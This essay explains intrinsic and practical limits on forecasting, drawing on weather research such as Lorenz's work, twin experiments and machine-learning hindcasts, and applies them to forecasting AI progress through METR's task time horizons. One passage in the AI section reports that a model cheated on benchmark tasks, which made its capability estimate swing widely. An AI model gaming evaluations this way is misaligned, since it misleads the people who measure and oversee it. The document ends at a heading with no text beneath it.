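# Intrinsic and practical limits on forecasting AI development

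## What are intrinsic and practical predictability, and what do they mean for forecasts of AI?

Predictability is the extent to which someone who knows a system's past and present can work out its future. Meteorologists have studied it since the 1950s, with the unusual advantage of issuing forecasts every day and learning within a week or two how good each one was. The entry on *predictability* in the American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology gives two reasons why predictability is limited. The first is that forecasters' knowledge and models of the system are imperfect. The second is that some physical systems may have limits that would remain even with arbitrarily accurate models and observations.

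A forecast's lead time is the time between making it and the moment it describes. Meteorologists distinguish two limits on lead time. The practical limit is the longest lead time that forecasts reach with current models and data. The intrinsic limit is the lead time beyond which nobody could predict the system, even with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect starting data. Better instruments or a better model can extend the practical limit but not the intrinsic one, so people who rely on forecasts should plan for several outcomes beyond the intrinsic limit.

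Forecasts of artificial intelligence raise the same question. Large investments and policy debates rely on estimates of how fast AI is improving, yet researchers disagree wildly about the pace, as the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) observe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Better data might settle some of that disagreement, but some of it might be impossible to settle in advance. The meteorologists' terms help to distinguish these cases, although AI differs from the atmosphere in ways that make the terms harder to apply.

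### How meteorologists define the two limits

Later work follows the definitions given by Edward Lorenz, the American meteorologist who helped found chaos theory. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Intraseasonal to Interannual Climate Prediction and Predictability* (2010) includes them. Intrinsic predictability is the extent to which prediction is "possible if an optimum procedure is used". Practical predictability is the extent to which "we ourselves are able to predict by the best-known ...", today or in the foreseeable future. Lorenz (1982) described two bounds on how far ahead the atmosphere's patterns can be predicted. The atmosphere's instability sets the upper bound, and the observed skill of working forecasts sets the lower one, since forecasters have already achieved it.

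"Optimum procedure" is vague, and later papers defined it more precisely. *Practical and Intrinsic Predictability of Severe and Convective Weather at the Mesoscales* (Melhauser and Zhang, 2012) takes it to mean nearly perfect knowledge of the atmosphere's state and a nearly perfect forecast model. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) adds nearly perfect boundary conditions, the outside influences that a forecast takes as given, and holds that nothing can extend the resulting limit. It defines practical predictability as the ability to predict given realistic uncertainties in all three. For day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes, it puts the practical limit at around ten days and the intrinsic limit at roughly two weeks, though the exact intrinsic limit remains in dispute.

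The word "nearly" is essential because a deterministic system (one whose present state fixes its whole future) could be predicted without limit if the model and data were exact. The intrinsic limit applies when some error remains, however small.

Both limits vary with the state of the atmosphere. Melhauser and Zhang studied a line of violent thunderstorms that formed over Nebraska and Iowa on 9–10 June 2003. They ran a forecast model 40 times from starting states that differed only by realistic measurement error. Some runs produced the long, bowed line of storms that was observed, while others produced separate cells. Five people ranked the runs by how well they matched the observed storm, and Melhauser and Zhang classed ten as good, twenty as fair and ten as poor. The good runs tended to have a stronger trough of low pressure high in the atmosphere, which suggests a practical limit, since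 better measurements of that trough might have improved the forecast. Melhauser and Zhang then made the starting differences nearly ten times smaller than typical observation errors. They concluded that better data might help, but that the real storm may have been close to a point where the weather could go either way and the limit is intrinsic.

### Sensitive dependence

Small errors matter so much because of sensitive dependence, the rapid growth of small differences in starting state that is the mark of chaos. A pocket calculator is enough to see it. The example comes from ECMWF's *Introduction to chaos, predictability and ensemble forecasts* (ECMWF is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts). Choose a number between −2 and 2, square it, subtract 2, and do the same to the result:

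$$x_{n+1} = x_n^2 - 2$$

Nothing in this rule is random. Here is what happens to two sequences, one starting from 0.4 and the other from 0.4001.

| Step | From 0.4 | From 0.4001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4000 | 0.4001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | −1.9936 | −1.9935 | 0.0001 |
| 8 | 1.6029 | 1.5951 | 0.0078 |
| 10 | −1.6759 | −1.7038 | 0.0279 |
| 13 | −0.1877 | −0.5968 | 0.4091 |
| 15 | 1.8604 | 0.7023 | 1.1580 |
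| 16 | 1.4610 | −1.5067 | 2.9677 |

A forecaster who misread the starting value by one part in four thousand would notice little error up to about the tenth step, but by the sixteenth the forecast would have the wrong sign.

Lorenz's 1996 paper *Predictability – a problem partly solved* treats the rate at which errors grow as the key to how predictable a system is. In the calculator example, the error doubles at each step on average, but unevenly. Over the first few steps, it rises and then falls back. An error of 0.0001 needs about 13 doublings to approach 1. Because the error doubles, a starting value ten times more accurate extends the forecast by only three or four steps, and one a thousand times more accurate extends it by about ten.

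With this rule, more precise measurement can always extend the forecast by a few steps, but in the atmosphere even that seems to fail. According to *Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975), errors in the smallest motions of the air reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After about a day, they have caused errors of about one degree and one metre per second in the large weather patterns. Those errors then double every three days, as if they had been there from the start. Measuring the small motions more finely therefore gains very little time, and Lorenz inferred an absolute limit of a few weeks for forecasting day-to-day weather.

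### Where errors enter a forecast

A cup of coffee is a simpler system than the weather, and it shows the separate sources of error more clearly. Suppose that the coffee cools at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature $T$ and the temperature $R$ of the room:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -k\,(T - R)$$

This is an equation of motion, which means it gives the rate of change at any moment from the state at that moment. If the coffee is at 80 °C, the room is at 20 °C and $k$ is 0.03 per minute, the equation predicts that the coffee will be at 44.4 °C in half an hour.

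Initial-condition error is an error in the estimated starting state, here from a misread thermometer. Parameter error is a wrong number in an equation whose form is right, here a wrong $k$. Boundary-condition error is a wrong value for something the forecaster takes as given rather than predicts, here $R$. The table shows how far off each error would make the forecast.

| Mistake | Error after 30 minutes | Error after 2 hours |
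|---|---|---|
| Coffee read as 82 °C, really 80 °C | 0.8 °C | 0.05 °C |
| $k$ taken as 0.033, really 0.03 | 2.1 °C | 0.5 °C |
| Room taken as 23 °C, really 20 °C | 1.8 °C | 2.9 °C |

After two hours, a misread starting temperature hardly affects the forecast, because the coffee ends near room temperature wherever it started. But an error in the assumed room temperature carries over almost entirely into the forecast. A better measurement of the starting state, which is what storm forecasts need most, would therefore do little for the coffee forecast. Which error dominates depends on the system and the lead time, so a forecaster has to work it out case by case.

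Structural model error, a wrong form of equation, is harder to put in such a table. Real coffee also loses heat by evaporation, fastest while it is hot, and no value of $k$ can make up for leaving this out. A value that fits the first ten minutes will make the model predict cooling that is too fast later. A forecaster who keeps refitting $k$ to new readings will see it drift downwards, and may well mistake one structural error for several parameter errors. The term "model error" covers both parameter and structural error. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a slightly wrong structure does more harm than a slightly wrong initial condition.

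For the weather, the counterpart of the room is what Palmer (2006), in *Predictability of Weather and Climate*, calls external effects, such as volcanoes and greenhouse gas emissions from human activity. These effects are themselves uncertain. In a 1965 paper, Lorenz considered whether the weather is deterministic at all. People affect it when they build large artificial lakes or clear vast forests, so calling the atmosphere deterministic implies that human behaviour is deterministic too. He thought a lack of determinism was an unlikely cause of the forecasting failures of the day, because observations and methods were still so poor. Human behaviour is harder to set aside when forecasting AI, because people's decisions are most of what drives its development.

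In practice, model error and initial-condition error mix. Weather services estimate the starting state by data assimilation, which combines new observations with a short forecast from the model itself, so a faulty model also makes the estimated starting state less accurate. Hacker, Hansen and colleagues argue in *Predictability* that predictability is a property of the real system, whose true behaviour nobody can fully know, so the two kinds of error may never be completely separable. Ziehmann (2000) points out in *Localized Lyapunov exponents and the prediction of predictability* that model errors often stay unknown until forecasts have failed.

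### Two kinds of prediction

Someone might ask how warm the coffee will be in ten minutes, or how much warmer it would end up if the heating were set five degrees higher. The answer to the second question is five degrees, and we can work that out without measuring the coffee's temperature.

Lorenz's *Climatic Predictability* makes this distinction for the climate. A prediction of the first kind starts from the present state and describes what will happen in chronological order. A prediction of the second kind describes how the system's typical behaviour would change under different boundary conditions. In Lorenz's example, a calculation of the climate that would result from doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide is a prediction of the first kind only if it comes with a prediction that carbon dioxide will double. Lorenz thought that people worried about the coming century would want a prediction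 of the first kind but, lacking the skill to make one, might have to settle for the second.

The National Research Council's *Report of a Workshop on Predictability and Limits-To-Prediction in Hydrologic Systems* (2002) suggests testing how much the boundary conditions contribute by seeing how far the predictions change when those conditions change. The two kinds also work together. Sea-surface temperature changes more slowly than the weather above it. If a warm patch of ocean shifts the odds of a wet winter, a forecaster can say something useful about the winter as far ahead as the patch itself is predictable, even though the weather on any given day can't be predicted that far ahead.

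### The time horizon, and what the terms become for AI

Applying these ideas to AI requires a quantity to forecast. The most widely discussed is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take to do the task. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025 and describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

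METR assembled a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a score that a computer can check. By Nguyen and Fithian's count there are 228. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR averages their successful times (using the geometric mean). For the 29% of tasks without valid timings, an expert's figure stands in. Each AI then tries every task several times, typically six. METR fits a curve for the AI's probability $p$ of success on a task that takes people a time $t$:

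$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the AI's ability, and $\beta$ reflects how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p$ equals one half, which is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not how long the AI works. AIs are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI with a two-hour horizon has about even odds across two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary widely from task to task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs and can be done by a newcomer with no background knowledge of the project.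 METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Most forecasts of the time horizon use a growth curve. The simplest assumes a fixed doubling time $d$, the time in which the horizon doubles:

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

A wrong value for $H_0$, the horizon today, is an initial-condition error, and a wrong value for $d$ is a parameter error. If growth is superexponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before, the equation has the wrong form and the error is structural. The formula doesn't include money or law, so anyone who extends the curve assumes that both will keep affecting progress much as they have so far.

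| Term | Weather forecast | AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| State | Today's temperatures, winds, pressure and moisture | Present capability, computing power, known methods, unreleased models |
| Model | Equations for the motion of air | A growth curve, or a simulation of AI research |
| Boundary conditions | Sea temperature, sunlight, greenhouse gases | Investment, law, deliberate slowdowns |
| Target | The weather in a place on a given day | A benchmark level by a given date, or the date of a milestone |

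Some of the AI entries are harder to observe than others. METR publishes horizons only for public models, so an outside forecaster sees the frontier with a delay and has to guess what companies hold back. Among forecasting models, a simulation is meant to represent the work that produces progress, such as AI's contribution to its own development. The AI Futures Model is one example, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version of it, by a METR researcher, that estimates when AI will do nearly all AI research and development. A simulation can include feedback that a simple curve leaves out, but it needs many more numbers, each open to parameter error.

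Lorenz's two kinds of prediction also apply to AI forecasts. Answering "When will an AI reach a time horizon of one month?" requires a forecast from the present state. "How much later would that be if investment halved?" is a question about changed boundary conditions, and someone could answer it well without any idea whether investment will halve. Published AI forecasts often mix the two. A date that assumes no new regulation is a conditional forecast, and it would go untested if new regulation were introduced.

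### A trend may be predictable when a breakthrough is not

Whether the weather or AI is predictable depends on the quantity being forecast and the lead time. The National Research Council pointed out in its 2010 assessment that a person who knows the air temperature at noon can predict the temperature at 12:05 with great confidence, but not the temperature some days later. Unusually wet or dry soil, by contrast, stays that way for weeks or months, and heat stored in the ocean persists for seasons or even years. Lorenz thought it conceivable that one-year averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, while ten-year averages might be predictable twenty years ahead but not a hundred. He added that one could make an excellent forecast for the next century by saying that no ice age will have begun.

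Averages of this sort come from coarse-graining, which means describing a system by its large or slow features and leaving out the small or fast ones. Aircraft engineers rely on coarse-graining to predict a wing's lift, even though they cannot predict each eddy of air over the wing.

An AI trend might be predictable for a similar reason. The frontier time horizon in a given month depends on many separate improvements in chips, data, training methods and software. If these are numerous and partly independent, late improvements tend to offset early ones, and the total grows smoothly even though nobody could have predicted when each idea would arrive. Computing power also has some inertia, because chips and buildings ordered this year keep adding to it in later years. This averaging doesn't apply to a particular breakthrough. For example, the month in which a model first proves a given theorem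 may depend on one team's choice of project.

The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that surprises will be independent, which past data cannot guarantee. Averaging smooths out independent surprises but not a shock that affects every contribution at once, such as a collapse in funding or a method that speeds up all research. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is a pattern found in the results, not one derived from theory. They do not dispute the pattern, but it does not itself explain why the growth should continue.

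The choice of quantity can even change a forecaster's view of the present. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first on that index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On the software engineering version, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164. Two people forecasting which company will lead next year could therefore disagree about which one leads now without either being mistaken.

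### Where the translation is loose

Meteorologists agree that the state of the atmosphere consists of temperature, pressure, wind and moisture at every point, which are physical quantities that instruments can measure, but AI has no agreed state variables. Nguyen and Fithian describe a time horizon as a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement of anything physical. When they refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, they found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AIs. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As in data assimilation, the estimate of the starting state already depends on a model, so an error in that model can be mistaken for a fact about the present.

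The estimates are also uncertain, and highly so for the strongest systems. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes this wide interval to the newest models having nearly exhausted the benchmark. The estimates also depend on how cheating is scored. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of its tasks in June 2026, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three resulting estimates: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 if they count as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. More runs of the same test would not have settled which estimate to use, because that depends on how "success" should be defined.

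METR has since added longer tasks. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe those capabilities as harder to measure. In a news report on their work, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that the best models can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. AI forecasters therefore have to work from measurements of the present that disagree more than those a weather service uses.

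AI also lacks agreed equations. To estimate the intrinsic limit for the weather, researchers run a very good model of the atmosphere from two nearly identical starting states and measure how fast the runs diverge, a method known as a twin experiment. The same experiment with the growth curve above would find no limit, because if $H_0$ is 1% too high, every later value is also 1% too high. This result follows from the formula, so we can't infer from it whether small events in real laboratories grow into large differences in what gets built.

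The boundary between the system and its surroundings is also unclear. A weather forecaster can treat sunlight as given because the weather does not affect the sun. But investment in AI and the politics around it both respond to what AI can do. Nguyen and Fithian credit the time-horizon plot with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, among others, took up. A forecaster who treats a slowdown as an outside condition leaves out how rising capability, and the published measurements of it, help cause the slowdown.

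## How far is weather forecasting from its intrinsic limit, and how is that known?

Forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes probably fall three to five days short of their intrinsic limit. This estimate comes from computer experiments, because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one small change. Experiments with physics-based weather models produce fairly similar estimates, but machine-learning models have recently produced very different ones. The reasons for the disagreement matter for estimating such limits in other systems.

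### How a twin experiment works

In its simplest form, a twin experiment has four steps.

1. Researchers take an estimate of the atmosphere's state on some date and make a second copy with tiny differences.
2. They run the same forecast model from both copies.
3. At each lead time, they measure how far apart the two runs are, for example in the winds several kilometres up.
4. They note when the difference stops growing. By then it has *saturated*: the two runs are no more alike than two states picked at random for that time of year.

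In 1982, Lorenz described the difference between the runs as the error a forecaster would make by assuming one state to be correct when the other is. Once this difference saturates, or stops growing, knowing the starting state helps no more than knowing the usual weather for the season, so the lead time at saturation is the estimated limit.

Most recent studies use a group of runs, called an ensemble, instead of a pair, and measure the spread among them. Which limit they estimate depends on how much the runs differ at the start. Differences as large as today's measurement errors give roughly the practical limit, and far smaller ones give the intrinsic limit. The gap between the two limits is the lead time that better measurements could add.

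Neither result includes model error, because the "truth" in a twin experiment is another run of the same model. Some researchers leave it out on purpose, as Judt (2018) did in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, a study of intrinsic predictability. A twin experiment therefore measures how far ahead the model's atmosphere is predictable. The result applies to the real atmosphere only if errors grow in the model as they do in reality.

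### Why tiny errors can impose a finite limit

In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed a reason why more accurate measurements eventually stop improving weather forecasts, although they always help in the calculator example.

The argument depends on small features changing faster than large ones. An error in the small features soon reaches its maximum size and begins to disturb features twice as large. Errors in those features take longer to grow, then disturb features twice as large again, and so on. Lorenz estimated that forecasters could predict individual cumulus clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

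Whether this produces a finite limit depends on how the energy of the wind is divided among features of different sizes. ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017) outlines the reasoning. Let $k$ be the wavenumber, which is high for small features, and suppose that the energy falls off as $k^{-p}$. The time that a feature takes to change substantially is then proportional to

$$\tau(k) \propto k^{-(3-p)/2}$$

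For the atmosphere's smaller features, up to a few hundred kilometres across, $p$ is about 5/3. Halving a feature's size then multiplies its time by $2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63. Suppose an error needs 24 hours to spread from features of 200 km to those of 400 km. Spreading from 100 km to 200 km then takes about 15 hours, and from 50 km to 100 km about 9.5 hours. The total barely grows as we add steps from still smaller features.

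| Size of the features where the error starts | Time until it reaches 400 km |
|---|---|
| 200 km | 24.0 hours |
| 100 km | 39.1 hours |
| 50 km | 48.6 hours |
| 12.5 km | 58.4 hours |
| 400 m | 64.2 hours |
| 40 cm | 64.9 hours |
| Infinitely small | 64.9 hours |

Measuring the air every 40 centimetres instead of every 400 metres would extend the forecast by less than 40 minutes. If $p$ were 3 or more, small features would change no faster than large ones. Each halving of the distance between measurements would then add at least as much time as the last, so better measurement could extend the forecast indefinitely.

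Lorenz's calculation was crude, with 21 linear equations that left out friction and the temperature contrasts that feed storms, and he cautioned against treating the results as final. The main objection, given by Rotunno and Snyder (2008) in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that he combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with an energy spectrum typical of ordinary turbulence. According to Zhang and colleagues, later turbulence models still confirmed the theory, although it remains unclear how well such models represent the real atmosphere.

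### Three estimates of the remaining gap

Researchers have since run similar tests with full weather models. This section draws mainly on those by Zhang and colleagues, whose definitions the previous section used; by Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*; and by Craig and Selz (2025), in *Flow-dependence of the intrinsic predictability limit and its relevance to forecast busts*.

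| | Zhang and colleagues | Selz and colleagues | Craig and Selz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing of the model's grid | 9 km | 40 km | 40 km |
| Starting dates | 6 | 12 | 183 |
| Runs per date at each error level | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Starting error, as a share of the current level | 100%, 10% | 100%, 50%, 20%, 10%, 0.1% | 100%, 10%, 1% |
| Possible gain in lead time | 3–5 days | 4–5 days | Varies by region and season |

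Zhang and colleagues ran the model ECMWF used for its daily forecasts, which has more than 900 million grid points. They made 20-day forecasts from three dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The spread among the forecasts stopped growing after 10 to 12 days with realistic starting errors, and after 14 to 15 days with errors a tenth as large.

Forecasts for 8 January 2016 illustrate saturation. The forecast made 15 days ahead missed a cold surge in northern Europe. Another run, whose starting state differed by only about a tenth of the usual measurement error, predicted slightly mild weather there and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures turned out near normal or a little above. The errors in these runs began in areas of rain and spread throughout the middle latitudes within three days.

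The limit also depends strongly on the size of the weather feature. Errors saturated in less than three days for features smaller than 200 km, and in less than ten days for those smaller than 1,000 km. The two-week limit therefore applies to large weather systems, and is little help in judging whether anyone could forecast a particular thunderstorm a week ahead.

As a check, Zhang and colleagues used a separate American model with a 3 km grid, fine enough to represent large thunderstorms directly. They could run only one pair of ten-day simulations, but the errors grew at much the same rate.

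Zhang and colleagues measured the practical limit with a conventional test, which counts a forecast as skilful while the correlation between predicted and observed departures from normal stays above 0.6. By this test, ECMWF's forecasts were skilful to about seven days ahead in the late 1980s and about ten by 2019. The team estimated that cutting the error in a forecast's starting conditions by 20% would add about a day, and halving it would add about two.

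To see what still smaller errors would bring, they fitted an equation to the growth of the error $\varepsilon$, scaled so that 1 means saturation:

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (a\varepsilon + b)(1 - \varepsilon)$$

The term $a\varepsilon$ represents error growth in proportion to the error already present. The constant $b$ represents error that thunderstorms and other small motions keep adding, even when $\varepsilon$ is almost zero. The factor $(1-\varepsilon)$ slows the growth near saturation. If $b$ were zero, a smaller starting error would always extend the forecast range. Because $b$ is above zero, improvements stop helping once $a\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $b$. When Zhang and colleagues put a starting error of one ten-billionth into the fitted equation, the curve was nearly identical to the one for a tenth of today's error. They concluded that further improvement might extend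 forecasts by only hours or even minutes.

Zhang and colleagues relied on the equation for this conclusion, because they never ran the weather model with errors below 10% of the current level. Selz and colleagues ran a German model, ICON, with errors as low as 0.1% of the current level. Nearly all of the gain of four to five days came from the first 90% of the reduction, so this direct test supports the inference by Zhang and colleagues.

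They also found that the process limiting the forecast changes at about that point. With today's starting errors, forecasts fail mostly because errors in the large-scale winds grow, and thunderstorms matter little on average. Once the starting error is cut by 90%, errors grow mainly through the heat released as water condenses in storm clouds. This heat amplifies small errors quickly and spreads them to larger scales, much as Lorenz described. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had reached a compatible conclusion after simulating two winter storms, in which large-scale errors dominated from the start. The process that limits forecasts now is therefore largely different from the one that sets the intrinsic limit, and forecasters can still gain several days by measuring the large-scale flow more accurately.

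Craig and Selz used 183 starting dates, enough to compare regions. In their preliminary results, the intrinsic limit is further out in the tropics than in the middle latitudes. In the northern middle latitudes, forecasts have much less room for improvement in summer than in winter. The burst of error growth from small scales lasts only about a day, after which large-scale dynamics again determine how fast errors grow. Regions and seasons with good forecasts therefore tend to have the most room for improvement.

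### Where the two-week figure came from

A two-week limit was conventional wisdom long before these experiments. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen et al., 2024) traces it to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and others. In the most realistic model then available, from the University of California, Los Angeles, errors doubled about every five days. Charney and his colleagues concluded from this that the limit was about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

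A doubling time alone cannot establish an intrinsic limit. If errors double every five days, they grow about sevenfold in two weeks (2.8 doublings). Each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by another five days. Only something like Lorenz's argument about small scales gives a reason to expect these gains to run out. Lorenz suggested "perhaps three weeks" and was reluctant to name a maximum. Shen and colleagues compare the two-week limit to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They regard both as reasonable extrapolations from limited observations, not as fundamental physics.

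In a preprint, *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, Shen's group went further and argued that Lorenz had not firmly established any upper bound. One of their reasons was that a sum of times like the one in the table above could converge or not, depending on how one divides the range of scales into steps. A referee called this reasoning wrong, because the physics of turbulence requires each step to be a multiple of the last, such as a doubling. The referee seems to be right, since dividing the range more finely adds steps but also shortens each one, and for $p$ below 3 the total stays finite.

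In the same exchange, Shen also objected that the adjustable numbers in the growth equation of Zhang and colleagues lack a physical interpretation. This is a fair criticism of the equation, but it does not affect the saturation times, which come directly from the model runs. Selz and colleagues also did not use the equation to find where the gains end in their 0.1% runs. The criticisms therefore weaken the historical case for a two-week limit more than the modern case.

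### Hindcasts that reach 30 days

A more direct challenge came from *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), which used GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather data. GraphCast learned from the data how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, without hand-written equations of motion. Because it is a neural network, researchers can calculate how a change in any starting value would alter the forecast.

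Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from the best available estimate of the atmosphere on a past date and compared its forecast with what happened. They then repeatedly made slight adjustments to the starting state to reduce the error, first for a two-day forecast and then for progressively longer ones. The resulting changes to the starting state were about as large as the typical errors in such estimates.

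They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, fitting each to the following 14 days. At ten days, the mean squared error was 86% lower than in forecasts from the unadjusted states, and the smallest reduction for any starting time was 77%. They extended the fit to 32 days for 61 of the starting times, and those runs passed the usual 0.6 test for 27.5 days, about twice the conventional limit.

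These are hindcasts, which are forecasts for a past date made after the event. Ordinary hindcasts use only the information available at the start, but these also used the outcome. In the calculator example, suppose a forecaster misreads 0.4001 as 0.4 and gets the wrong sign at the sixteenth step. Someone who later sees all sixteen true values can adjust the starting number until the sequence fits, and will arrive at 0.4001. This proves that a good starting number existed, but the forecaster still has no way to find one for the next sequence, whose values nobody has seen. Vonich and Hakim say their method cannot yet identify the better starting states in real time.

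The fitting can also hide a faulty model. If the forecaster had the calculator rule slightly wrong, some starting number might still reproduce the true sequence for a while by compensating for the error in the rule. To test for this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to another machine-learning model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather's average error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day, and some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse.

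The 21% may understate the real improvement in the starting states. GraphCast starts from two states six hours apart and Pangu-Weather from one, so half of the adjusted information was lost. Converting the data to Pangu-Weather's finer grid also introduced errors. Even so, much of the improvement seems to have been specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim have since begun trying to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model, in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*.

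The hindcasts don't clearly refute the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should have worked for 30 days in a model that leaves out small scales. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large-scale flow only weakly. This is a serious argument, but the fit gives the starting state a lot of freedom to absorb the effects of later events. In the runs fitted for only 14 days, the error stayed small until day 14 and then began to grow much as it does early in an ordinary forecast. The advantage disappeared near day 30, roughly two weeks after the fitted period ended.

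Vonich and Hakim also define the limit differently, as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error. By that definition, the limit can be long even if two nearly identical states diverge quickly, so their 30 days and the two weeks from twin experiments measure different things.

### Why AI weather models miss the butterfly effect

GraphCast is also poorly suited to testing Lorenz's argument, because it lacks the mechanism in dispute. In this mechanism, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect, tiny errors that begin at small scales grow very fast, and the smaller they are, the faster they grow at first. When Vonich and Hakim ran a twin experiment in GraphCast, the differences shrank at first and then doubled about once a day, without any early burst of growth.

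Other AI weather models have the same gap. Craig and Selz tested four, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. All four came close to the error growth of a physics-based model when the starting errors were realistic. But when the starting errors were tiny, the results implied that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit, which Craig and Selz consider incorrect.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the gap to coarse training data. The data record the atmosphere at widely spaced points, often every 6 to 24 hours, so they miss the motions in which the butterfly effect begins. A model can learn the average influence of those motions on large-scale weather without representing them, and so avoid their fast-growing errors. In their account, this helps explain why AI models forecast so well.

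A test of this idea used a simplified system, also devised by Lorenz, in which 8 large, slow variables interact with 256 small, fast ones. Neural networks of the same design were trained on different selections of the data. Networks trained on only the large variables, at every tenth time step, forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect. Errors in the large variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. Networks trained on every variable at every step reproduced the fast growth, but their forecasts of the large variables were about seven times worse.

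Hassanzadeh and colleagues then tested the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which have different time steps, running each on its own. The 24-hour version stayed skilful for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for only 2.0 days. Tiny errors also grew much faster in the one-hour version, which is closer to how they grow in physics-based models.

The Pangu-Weather result is weaker evidence than the result from the simplified system, where the true error growth is known. The one-hour version takes 24 steps to cover a day, so its own small errors can accumulate over more steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that part of its rapid error growth near the poles is an unphysical instability. They also do not claim that the model reproduces the real butterfly effect, since even hourly data leave out most small motions.

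In another test, they trained networks to run the weather backwards. One reconstructed past weather with skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its forward counterpart. Friction and mixing erase information as time passes, so a faithful model run in reverse should break down almost at once. A network that can run backwards for days has learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one, in which errors grow more slowly. This makes it useful for forecasting but unreliable for estimating the intrinsic limit of forecasts.

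### An estimate of the limit inherits the model's errors

The same atmosphere thus appears to have a limit of about two weeks in one kind of model and no limit in another. Smaller modelling choices also affect the estimate. On a 40 km grid, ICON cannot represent individual thunderstorms, so it approximates their combined effect. Selz and colleagues included random variation in that approximation. Leaving it out raised the estimated limit by 5 to 10% when starting errors were small, but made no such difference with errors of today's size. It would therefore be hard to tell from an ordinary forecast that the estimated limit was wrong.

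It is also unclear whether a better model would lengthen or shorten the estimated limit. Zhang and colleagues expect finer models to contain more small-scale instability, which would shorten it, but they also note Lorenz's suggestion that adding the missing processes could lengthen it. Agreement among the physics-based models is good evidence against a mistake peculiar to one of them, but they could share a mistake because they all use similar equations and approximate many of the same processes inside clouds.

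In 1969, Lorenz tried to measure how forecast errors grow without using a model. According to Shen and colleagues, he searched weather records for pairs of dates on which the atmosphere had looked alike and measured how quickly the weather diverged afterwards. The records were too short to contain any really close pairs, so he assumed a formula for how small errors grow and used it to extrapolate from the large differences he could observe. This gave a doubling time of less than three days. His result therefore still depended on a model of how small errors grow, and those errors determine the intrinsic limit.

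The practical limit is better established than the intrinsic one, because forecasters can compare thousands of past forecasts with the weather that followed. Those comparisons show that useful forecasts are possible out to about ten days. The intrinsic limit is still inferred from models. For the middle latitudes, the physics-based estimate of about two weeks remains more credible, because the AI models that contradict it lack the small-scale motions on which the limit depends.

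## Can a slightly wrong model do more harm than a slightly wrong starting point?

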